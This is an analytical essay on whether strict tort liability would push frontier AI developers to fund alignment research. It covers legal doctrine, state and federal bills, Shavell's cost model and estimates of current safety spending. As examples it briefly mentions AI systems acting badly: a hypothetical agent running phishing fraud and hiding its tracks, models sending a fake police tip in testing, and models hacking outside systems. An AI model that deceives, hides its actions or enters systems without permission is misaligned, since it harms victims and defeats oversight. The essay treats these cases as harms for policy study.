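# Whether strict liability would lead frontier AI developers to fund alignment research

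## What strict liability is and what research it is supposed to finance

Tort law is the branch of civil law that determines when someone who injures another person must compensate them. Its usual rule is negligence, under which whoever causes a harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. For a few activities, American courts instead apply strict liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it no matter how careful they were. Some legal scholars, and recently some legislators, want to extend strict liability to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

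Supporters of strict liability argue partly that it would compensate victims. They also predict that developers who have to pay for the harm their models cause will spend money learning how to reduce it, and that much of this money will go to alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Testing this prediction requires careful definitions, because "strict liability" can mean several quite different proposals, and "safety research" can mean either discovering something new or applying existing knowledge.

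### Paying with and without fault

A contractor blasting rock for a new road uses a licensed crew and the right size of charge, and warns the neighbours, but the blast still cracks the foundation of a house two streets away. Under negligence, the homeowner has to show that the contractor did something wrong. She can't, so she pays for her own repairs. Under strict liability, which most American courts apply to blasting, she needs to prove only that the blast cracked the foundation. This gives the contractor a reason to consider options that would probably never come up in a negligence trial, such as digging instead of blasting, or trying a pattern of charges that nobody in the trade uses yet.

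*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives a comparable example for AI. A user tells an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal strangers' identities. It also covers its tracks, so even a careful user would neither prevent nor notice the fraud. Under negligence, the victims must name a specific precaution that the developer skipped and that would have stopped the agent, but such a precaution may not exist. The developer would have to pay under strict liability even if there were none.

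Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the gap extends beyond this one case. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects judges in AI cases to check similarly whether a company used well-established alignment techniques, but not whether anyone should have built the system given how little was known about controlling it. Courts have had few chances to test this forecast.

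According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, frontier AI development for now falls largely under the common law of torts, the rules judges have built up case by case. In practice that mostly means negligence, which requires fault. The Trump administration favors this arrangement, although its language can sound like a call for strict liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Taken literally, that would mean liability without fault, but Bessent was defending existing law against new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents in existing law on who pays for a rogue agent's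 damage or on how careful a developer has to be.

The main alternative to negligence is products liability, the law of defective goods, and lawyers dispute whether it applies to AI models at all. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts that in 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss a product claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the claim would succeed. Even if courts clearly accepted that AI models are products, this would bring less strict liability than one might expect. American product law is strict about manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design. For design defects, most courts ask whether the maker passed over a reasonable alternative, which is close to a negligence inquiry. A misbehaving model is nearly always a design problem, since every copy is the same.

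### Why courts may not treat AI like explosives

The blasting rule is part of the doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities. The usual modern test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage. Whoever carries out the activity must pay for the physical harm that results.

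The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks frontier AI qualifies for strict liability. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, because the risk stays high even with safeguards. A judge could question several parts of this argument.

A developer's obvious defense against strict liability is that its activity is in common usage. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines already run agents built on them. The developer's lawyers would cite the Restatement's commentary, which treats the distribution of gas and electricity as common usage even though few companies do it, because the pipes and wires reach almost every building.

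The doctrine also covers only physical harm, so it would not help the victims in Weil's phishing case, who lost money. Courts have mostly refused to call the sale of handguns abnormally dangerous, reasoning that the danger lies in what buyers do with them, and a developer whose model helped a terrorist would make the same argument. Finally, someone would have to prove that reasonable care cannot reduce the risk to an ordinary level. A century of cracked foundations established this for dynamite, but nobody has established it for AI in the same way.

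Ramakrishnan has a more basic objection. Foundation models, the general-purpose models at the core of frontier systems, produce large benefits for people who never pay the developer. Negligence lets a court give those benefits some weight. Strict liability makes the developer pay for all of the harm even though the developer captures only part of the benefit, so it may discourage releases that would have been worthwhile. Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence so that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong), the victim can get to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The phishing victims could then take their case to a jury, and the developer could still win by showing that it had been careful. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different kinds of AI harm should fall under negligence,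 products liability, strict liability or special statutes, depending on the setting.

With the common law this uncertain, advocates have turned to legislatures.

### What would set strict liability off

The proposals differ in what triggers payment, and the trigger changes what a developer would want to know.

The broadest rule covers every harm a model causes, from identity theft upwards. Claims would arrive steadily, most of them for modest sums, and a developer would soon see from its legal bills which kinds of misbehaviour cost it most. Research on preventing those would quickly save the developer money, so research on disasters that have never happened would have to compete with it for funding.

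Another version applies strict liability only to harm from dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to design pathogens or break into computer networks. Negligence would cover other harm, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. This version is the closest to the blasting doctrine. It gives developers a reason to find out whether a model has such capabilities and how to remove them, but they could also avoid the liability without doing any research, by not releasing the model to the public.

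The narrowest rule applies only to catastrophes, and the fullest text of it is a model bill for state legislatures, Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), published in July 2026. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous by statute, which spares judges the argument above. A frontier developer would then pay without regard to fault if its model caused any of the following:

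- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

A developer could not escape liability by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Developers in the chain that produced the model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full sum from any one of them. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt from the new liability, and contracts that shift its costs to them would be void.

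Below the thresholds, existing law still applies. If a model kills 99 people, their families must prove negligence or a defect, but a hundredth death would bring all the deaths under strict liability. Deaths from separate events count together if they occur within twelve months, even if different models from the same developer caused them. A hundred suicides in a year would therefore count as a catastrophe under this text if plaintiffs could prove that a company's chatbots caused them. For a single large disaster, the developer faces a small chance of owing damages that may exceed everything it owns, which gives it much less reason to spend on prevention than the size of the damages suggests.

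Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, fits none of these versions neatly. Its House counterpart, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes developers of very large models strictly liable, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", for injuries to people who were not using the model. This applies only if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have anticipated it. Since many torts depend on a state of mind, a court would presume that the model had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a person who acted the same way, unless the developer rebuts this.

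So the developer's own care is irrelevant under the bill, but the model's conduct still has to fall below a human standard. The arrangement resembles an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs. It covers the phishing agent. It does not cover a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen, because the user intended the harm. It also excludes a "capabilities failure", where the model performs worse than its user expected without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. Of all the proposals, this one probably comes closest to making developers liable for misalignment as such. However, a developer escapes liability if it proves that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, so the bill gives it no reason to make its models any safer once they reliably meet that standard.

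SB 358 has not become law. A Senate committee recommended holding it for further study on 18 March 2025, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Supporters introduced a new version in the House in February 2026. This version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the size threshold for models and protects users as well as bystanders. It also turns meeting the human standard of care into an absolute defence against any liability, including under existing law, so some victims could be worse off than they are now. A House committee set this bill aside for study as well, on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

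### The federal bills of autumn 2026

The clearest case of strict liability in Congress is the CLAIM Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a draft in the House on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

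The Senate proposals would still require plaintiffs to prove fault. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill on AI agents that hack. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley described it as making AI firms liable for "reckless" design. Stanciuc describes it as imposing liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the difference matters to plaintiffs, but neither standard is strict liability. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

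A separate group of senators has discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This is a negligence standard with government oversight. The same draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, it could override a state strict-liability statute before anyone had sued under it.

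Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). That improves the odds of some liability law, though it might not impose liability without fault.

### Research, and the use of what is already known

Three overlapping kinds of work are at stake, and events of 2026 illustrate each of them.

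Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A developer would much prefer to discover such behavior in testing, before it leads to a lawsuit.

Alignment research in the narrow sense tries to change what a model tends to do. AI firms disclosed in 2026 that frontier models had hacked government websites and outside companies. An alignment researcher wants a way to train agents to stay out of systems they have no permission to enter, even in situations nobody thought to test.

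Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. With the fake tip, that would mean finding out whether the model internally represented the tip as false, and what led it to send the tip anyway. A cheaper, related method is to read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, urged senators at Hawley's hearing to have those records preserved and to require evaluations during development and internal use.

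Weil lists alignment and interpretability research among the things a liable company might pay for, along with changes to a system's architecture and testing before release. Some of this spending only applies existing knowledge, such as installing a monitor that rivals already use or running standard tests on a new model. Negligence already gives developers a reason to do these things, because a plaintiff can point to the established safeguard and show that the defendant left it out. But if the only thing that would have stopped the phishing agent is a training method no one has invented, a developer under negligence owes nothing for lacking it. A developer under strict liability pays for the fraud anyway, and so has a reason to look for the method. The case that strict liability would finance research rests on this incentive to seek new knowledge.

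The line between routine care and research is not perfectly clear. Courts have sometimes faulted manufacturers for failing to investigate their own products, so negligence liability can cover some research. Evaluation can fall on either side of the line. Running a known test is routine, but devising a test for an ability no one has yet measured can take a research team many months and may produce nothing.

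## Why paying for all harm could make research worth funding

Weil first made the case at length in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer and its customers get most of the gains from a model, while much of the risk falls on strangers who never agreed to it. Companies do too much of an activity when other people bear its costs, so economists usually recommend making companies internalise those costs, or bear them themselves. A tax does this for carbon dioxide, because a ton of it does about the same damage whoever emits it. Nobody can price the risk of a training run that way in advance. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead make developers pay for harm after their models cause it.

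Weil expects liability for all harm to produce research that regulation can't. A regulator can order companies to follow established safety practices, but it has no good way to order them to discover new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong has its own reason to work out what would help, and it employs many of the people who could. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said the key advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know how to make these systems safe.

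Weil doesn't set the argument out as a list, but it comes down to four premises:

1. The developer pays for all the harm its models cause, however careful it was.
2. Alignment research lowers that harm.
3. The developer itself gains enough from the reduction to cover the cost of the research.
4. Research beats the developer's other ways of lowering the bill.

The prediction depends on all four. Weil has focused mostly on getting developers to pay, and he acknowledges weaknesses elsewhere. Alignment research is a public good, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*, so rivals can use it without sharing the cost. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the original paper, predicts that developers would move more slowly as well as invest more in alignment. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a developer that isn't confident in a system and waits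 six months for better interpretability tools. That is how Weil hopes developers will behave, but if someone else builds the tools, the developer hasn't paid for any research.

### The developer's calculation

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced the standard model of how liability affects spending on safety. The model covers accidents of every kind. Applied to a frontier developer, it uses three quantities: the developer's spending on research, R; the size of a possible harm, H; and the probability of that harm, p(R), which falls as R rises.

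Under strict liability the developer can expect to pay p(R) × H in damages, on average, on top of what it spends on research. Its total cost is

R + p(R) × H

and it chooses the R that makes this total smallest. The most promising projects come first, so each further dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before. The developer goes on spending until one more dollar of research saves exactly one dollar of expected payments. In calculus, it stops where −p′(R) × H = 1.

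If damages equal the harm, this total is also the combined cost to society of research and injuries. A developer that cares only about its own money therefore picks the amount of research that a well-informed government would have picked for it. Weil is describing this result when he writes that strict liability leads companies to invest in precaution until marginal costs equal marginal benefits. The court only has to put a value on the harm after it happens, without working out how much research was appropriate.

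To get this simple result, Shavell assumed that everyone is risk neutral, meaning that they treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. He also assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run.

### Two research programmes

Suppose a developer is considering two research programmes that cost $150 million each. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show which assumptions matter.

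One programme deals with everyday harm, meaning harm to identifiable people on a scale courts handle routinely, such as an injury, a suicide or a fraud. The developer's models cause $1 billion of such harm a year, and the programme would cut this by 20%. The other programme deals with catastrophic harm, on the scale of mass deaths or many billions of dollars. Each year there is a 0.10% chance that one of the developer's models causes a $5 trillion disaster, and the programme would lower that chance to 0.08%.

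| Programme | Cost | Expected yearly harm without it | Expected yearly harm with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm | $150 million | $1 billion | $800 million | $200 million |
| Catastrophic harm | $150 million | $5 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |

A developer that pays for all harm funds both programmes. Its net gain is $50 million on everyday harm and $850 million on catastrophic harm, though the second figure assumes that it could pay $5 trillion, which no company can. The table includes only one year of savings for each programme, as if its methods went out of date along with the models they were designed for. The reductions are averages over success and failure, so a project with an even chance of cutting everyday harm by 40% or achieving nothing counts as a 20% cut.

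On these numbers, the developer would not fund every programme that works. A second everyday programme, as effective as the first, would remove 20% of the remaining $800 million of annual harm. That would save $160 million, so the developer would fund it too. A third would cost $150 million but save only $128 million, so the developer would instead compensate the victims of the remaining $640 million of harm a year.

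The everyday programme pays only if the developer expects to bear at least 75% of the harm it prevents, and courts may award less than that. Weil points out in the AXRP interview that damages for a death generally leave out the value of life to the person who died. Awards therefore tend to be somewhat lower than the value federal regulators place on a life, which the interviewer put at about $10 million. If awards averaged 70% of the true harm, the everyday programme would save the developer $140 million, less than it costs, and the developer would drop it. The catastrophic programme would still pay if awards covered only 15% of the harm.

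Random jury errors weaken the argument less than consistently low awards do. If juries award too much about as often as too little, the developer's expected bill stays the same. Weil made this point about punitive damages, which would require juries to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, but it also applies to ordinary damages.

Whether the developer funds the catastrophic programme depends heavily on how likely it thinks a disaster is. It can roughly estimate the everyday harm its models cause from last year's claims, but it has no such record for a $5 trillion disaster. If its executives put the yearly chance at 0.01% instead of 0.10%, and still expect research to cut it by a fifth, they would calculate a saving of only $100 million and reject the programme. They could not discover the mistake from their legal bills. Weil proposes requiring insurance so that an insurer,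 who is less enthusiastic about the product, also has to estimate the risk.

### Savings that arrive late

The developer pays its researchers now and saves on damages later. If its investors expect 10% a year, $200 million saved in three years is worth about $150 million today, and the everyday programme just breaks even. If the saving takes four years to arrive, it is worth $137 million today and the programme loses money. At 20% a year, the programme loses money even if the saving arrives in two years. The catastrophic programme is worth funding at 10% even if its saving takes 19 years to arrive, and at 20% the limit is 10 years. Both rates are assumptions, since developers don't publish the ones they use for safety research.

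The delay could be longer than four years. A team may need two years to make an idea work in a commercial model, and the developer would not have had to pay immediately for the injuries it then prevents. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that tort claims often take several years, and sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. With two years of research and three years of litigation, the everyday programme's $200 million is worth $124 million today.

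Delay probably matters less than this in practice. Most viable claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and defendants start paying their lawyers long before then. In many states, a losing defendant also owes interest for some of the time before the judgment. More importantly, some research stays useful for longer than a year. If the everyday programme saved $200 million in each of years four, five and six, it would be worth about $374 million today at a 10% discount rate, and the developer would easily fund it. Discounting mainly discourages research that soon becomes obsolete, such as a fix for one quirk of one model.

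Weil worries about delay for another reason. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he says AI might advance so fast that developers make their most important decisions before courts have ruled on the first serious injuries. Judges can't announce a rule until a case reaches them. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so Weil wants legislatures to settle the rule early.

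In the example, a developer that thinks there is an even chance that courts will apply strict liability, and otherwise expects to owe nothing, will value the everyday programme at $100 million and won't fund it. To fund it, the developer would have to be at least 75% sure that courts will apply strict liability. Few company lawyers would be that confident today, because the common law is so unsettled.

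### What a careful developer owes under negligence

Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the $1 billion of everyday harm its models cause. If a $150 million research programme cuts that harm to $800 million, the developer still owes nothing, so the programme saves it no damages. The same is true of the programme aimed at catastrophic harm. Research would save damages only if a court would find the developer careless for not having done it, so the comparison with strict liability depends on what courts count as reasonable care.

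Weil expects the courts' inquiry to be narrow. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says courts will look for an "off the shelf technique or practice" that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the injury.

Courts can hold a company liable even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing risk in frontier AI development, cites a tugboat case from 1932. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast, but neither tug had a working radio. Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. An AI developer could likewise be held liable for ignoring a published safeguard, even if all its rivals ignored it too.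 The paper adds that developers strengthen the case against themselves when they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, because a plaintiff can argue that reasonable care requires meeting those standards.

But radios were already on sale in 1928, when the barges sank, and the court did not blame the tug owners for failing to invent them. Similarly, negligence law generally would not hold an AI developer liable for failing to invent alignment techniques that do not yet exist.

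Shavell's distinction between care and activity helps explain why. Care is how safely someone does something, and activity is how much of it they do. Courts judging negligence mostly look at care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route. Drivers who are liable only for negligence therefore drive carefully but too much. Under strict liability, they would pay for every accident they caused, so they would take the prettier route only when it was worth the risk to other people.

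In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that common activities should not be exempt from strict liability, because people can do too much of a common activity as easily as of a rare one. Courts have shown little sign of agreeing, but if they did, AI developers would lose one of their best defences.

Research doesn't fit neatly into either of Shavell's categories. It resembles care, because it makes each use of a model safer. But courts can't tell which research would have succeeded, so they are likely to leave it out of the negligence inquiry, as they do the truck driver's choice of route. Suppose the developer turns down the everyday programme in 2026 and an agent defrauds someone in 2028. Under negligence, the victim would have to prove that the programme would have found the right method in time, and that the method would have stopped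 this particular fraud. Under strict liability, nobody has to prove this. The developer guesses in 2026 whether the research is worth doing, and pays if it guesses wrong.

### Whether negligence reaches the decision to release

A developer that can't make a model safe can still decide not to release it. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a court would fault the developer for the release itself.

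Weil wrote in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that, under current law, not building or deploying a system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, he says, a court can't name any precaution the developer should have taken, so the developer isn't negligent.

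Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law, because releasing a model despite a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce can itself be careless. Courts have said similar things. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, the British judge Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there.

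Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would accept Weil's distinction. Judges tolerate the truck driver's detour because everyone drives, but no comparable custom excuses the release of a dangerous AI system. Judges typically tell jurors only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer that told them its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent would risk punitive damages, because it would be admitting that it released something it couldn't control. Ramakrishnan looked for an AI developer that had tried this defence and found none. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

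Ramakrishnan seems right that negligence law can cover a decision to release a product, but his examples suggest that it won't do so often. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an extreme case, very unlike a frontier model with many satisfied users. The cricket club in *Bolton v. Stone* won because the Lords thought the chance of hitting someone was too small to require more precautions. OpenAI's defence is that it was careful, and strict liability would remove that defence.

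The effect on research depends on how close the models' benefits are to their harm. Suppose a jury could weigh the benefits of the developer's models against their $1 billion of everyday harm. If the benefits are $10 billion, releasing the models is reasonable with or without the research programme, and the programme still saves the developer nothing. If the benefits are only $900 million, the release is careless without the programme and reasonable with it. The programme then saves the developer $1 billion, five times what it would save under strict liability. Negligence could therefore give developers a strong incentive to fund research on models that are barely worth releasing, but a much weaker one if their models are successful.

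No jury will be that precise, and the uncertainty makes the two rules more similar in effect. A developer that expects to lose half its cases under negligence, whatever it does, owes $500 million on average. The research programme reduces the harm and lowers this to $400 million, but the $100 million saving is less than the programme's cost. If juries also gave the developer credit for the research, so that it lost only 40% of its cases, it would owe $320 million. The saving would then be $180 million, and the developer would fund the programme.

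### Failing to test

It is easier to base a negligence case on missing evaluation than on missing alignment research, because failing to test a model can itself be negligent. Victims can point to a test that the company could have run and didn't, rather than having to name a missing invention. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or installing reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to make a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company is already liable under existing law.

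Plaintiffs do have to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury. If the developer would have missed the problem even with the test, or found it and released the model anyway, skipping the test did not cause the injury. Weil argues that this link is very hard to prove because AI models are opaque, and he counts the difficulty as another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often require less proof when the usual standard would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The court reasoned that overdoses are negligent because they make such injuries more likely, so when such an injury followed an overdose, the jury could infer that the overdose had caused it.

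An untested model is a harder case than an overdose because the patient did swallow the extra pills, whereas a test would have protected people only if it had detected the behaviour and the company had acted on the result. Courts may well extend the reasoning to AI developers, but no developer can yet be sure that they will.

Strict liability might weaken one reason to test. Test results can help plaintiffs prove that a model caused their injury and that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that this discourages testing under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, though, a developer that doesn't test also risks being found careless for not testing. Under strict liability, it owes compensation whether or not it tested, so this reason to test largely disappears. Testing still saves money by revealing problems the developer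 can fix, and for everyday harms the savings may be large.

So Weil's contrast applies better to alignment and interpretability research than to evaluation. It is clearest when a model hurts people even though its developer ran the known tests and installed the known safeguards, and a jury would think the model worth releasing. How often this happens depends on juries. Ramakrishnan expects them to rarely excuse a developer whose model steals from people or encourages a teenager to kill himself. If that is right, developers already pay for much of that harm under negligence, and switching to strict liability would add less research than Weil predicts.

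## What developers already fund without strict liability

Developers have reasons to fund safety research that are unrelated to legal damages. Customers want reliable models, accidents bring bad publicity, some founders and researchers believe in the work, and governments have started asking about it. Strict liability can add only the research that these motives and existing negligence law would leave unfunded. The example of the two research programmes left these motives out, so a developer that owed no damages gained nothing by preventing harm. If developers do gain something, strict liability would add less research than the example suggests.

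### What developers spend now

The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company, and Anthropic itself warns against reading too much into the share. Safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains.

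Even so, 6% is a lot of money. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025. Epoch's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If research still took 60% of the computing bill, as it did in 2025, and safety took 6% of that, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on computing for safety work in three months, excluding salaries. That would pay for two of the example's $150 million programmes. The estimate is crude, and "safety work" may cover more than alignment research.

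OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), and the company also paused some frontier training. The 20% can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because monitoring mostly applies existing methods. But it shows that a developer will accept a large safety expense without a strict liability statute.

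Other measures are harder to compare between companies. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's staff costs doesn't separate safety researchers from other staff, and developers have no agreed definition of a safety researcher. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* was an attempt to answer that question from public data, but a commenter objected that labs publish very little of their work on frontier capabilities. Counting publications will make a lab look more devoted to safety than it is if it publishes its safety work and keeps the rest secret, and will make Google DeepMind look less devoted because it publishes a lot of other science.

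Outside grants add to the total, but much of this money doesn't come from the developers' own budgets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names employees of frontier labs and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of AI safety, and worries that a fall in the value of AI companies would reduce what they can all give at the same time. A liability award that caused a developer's share price to collapse could therefore reduce safety grants too.

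Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that developers regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Until something like this exists, outsiders cannot say with much confidence how much safety research the industry funds.

The current level could also be far too low. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on making models more capable. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 25% at full speed to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the risk starts higher. These results depend on how Gan calibrated the model, but they illustrate that a lab doing more safety research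 has to serve its customers less or improve its models more slowly.

### Reputation, conviction and regulation

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that misuse, malfunctions and wider disruption can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. A developer therefore has some reason to prevent harm even to people who never use its models, as long as the public hears about the harm and knows whose model caused it. Fraud that nobody traces to a model, for example, doesn't hurt the developer's reputation. A company that causes a scandal also doesn't bear all the damage to trust, since customers may become warier of its rivals too.

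Leaders who believe in alignment research may fund it even when it brings no publicity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The trust's members and the founders could keep research going that ordinary shareholders would cut.

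A duty to balance interests doesn't set how much a company must spend, and a company that cares about safety still has to compete. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, which suggests that its present allocation partly reflects what its rivals are doing.

Regulation gives developers a third, so far fairly weak, motive. Several recent state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Anthropic supported those laws but argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Most such efforts are still voluntary.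 A company can comply with a disclosure law by describing the tests it already runs, so these laws probably support evaluation more than they support the search for new alignment methods.

Developers' motives for safety work are hard to tell apart. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They may have feared a scandal, a new law or a negligence suit, or they may simply not have wanted to help anyone make a weapon.

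### Selling a safer model to businesses

AI providers can have a commercial motive to invest in safety even when they aren't liable for harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing businesses. Suppose the businesses are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency pays a penalty or loses reputation, while the provider isn't liable and loses no reputation. The provider still has a reason to make the model safer, because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them fewer of these losses.

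Events happen in a fixed order. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides whether to do further safety training on its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The variable n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own, both measured by amount of data. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less than the agency's own. The number b sets the size of the accident costs that more training can reduce, β sets how quickly training reduces them, and a covers every cost that training can't remove.

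More expensive accidents lead to more safety training, but with diminishing returns. If β is 1 and the agencies do some of the training themselves, total safety training grows roughly with the square root of the accident cost, b, so accidents must become about four times as expensive for it to double.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from other agencies. Because part of its gain is their loss, agencies generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces profits, which leaves each agency less to gain from lower costs, so each one aims for less safety as more agencies enter the market. The provider's incentive to do safety training grows with the number of agencies, since one improvement to its model helps them all. With enough agencies, the provider may do so much safety training that the agencies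 do none themselves.

The developer can still fund too little research, because it has to share the benefit with its customers. Suppose that all the harm the everyday programme would prevent falls on business customers, so that the programme saves them $200 million a year, and that they can't do the research themselves. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the developer can raise its fees by only $100 million, less than the programme's $150 million cost. Together, the customers would be willing to pay more to get the research done, but each negotiates separately and none has a reason to pay for the others.

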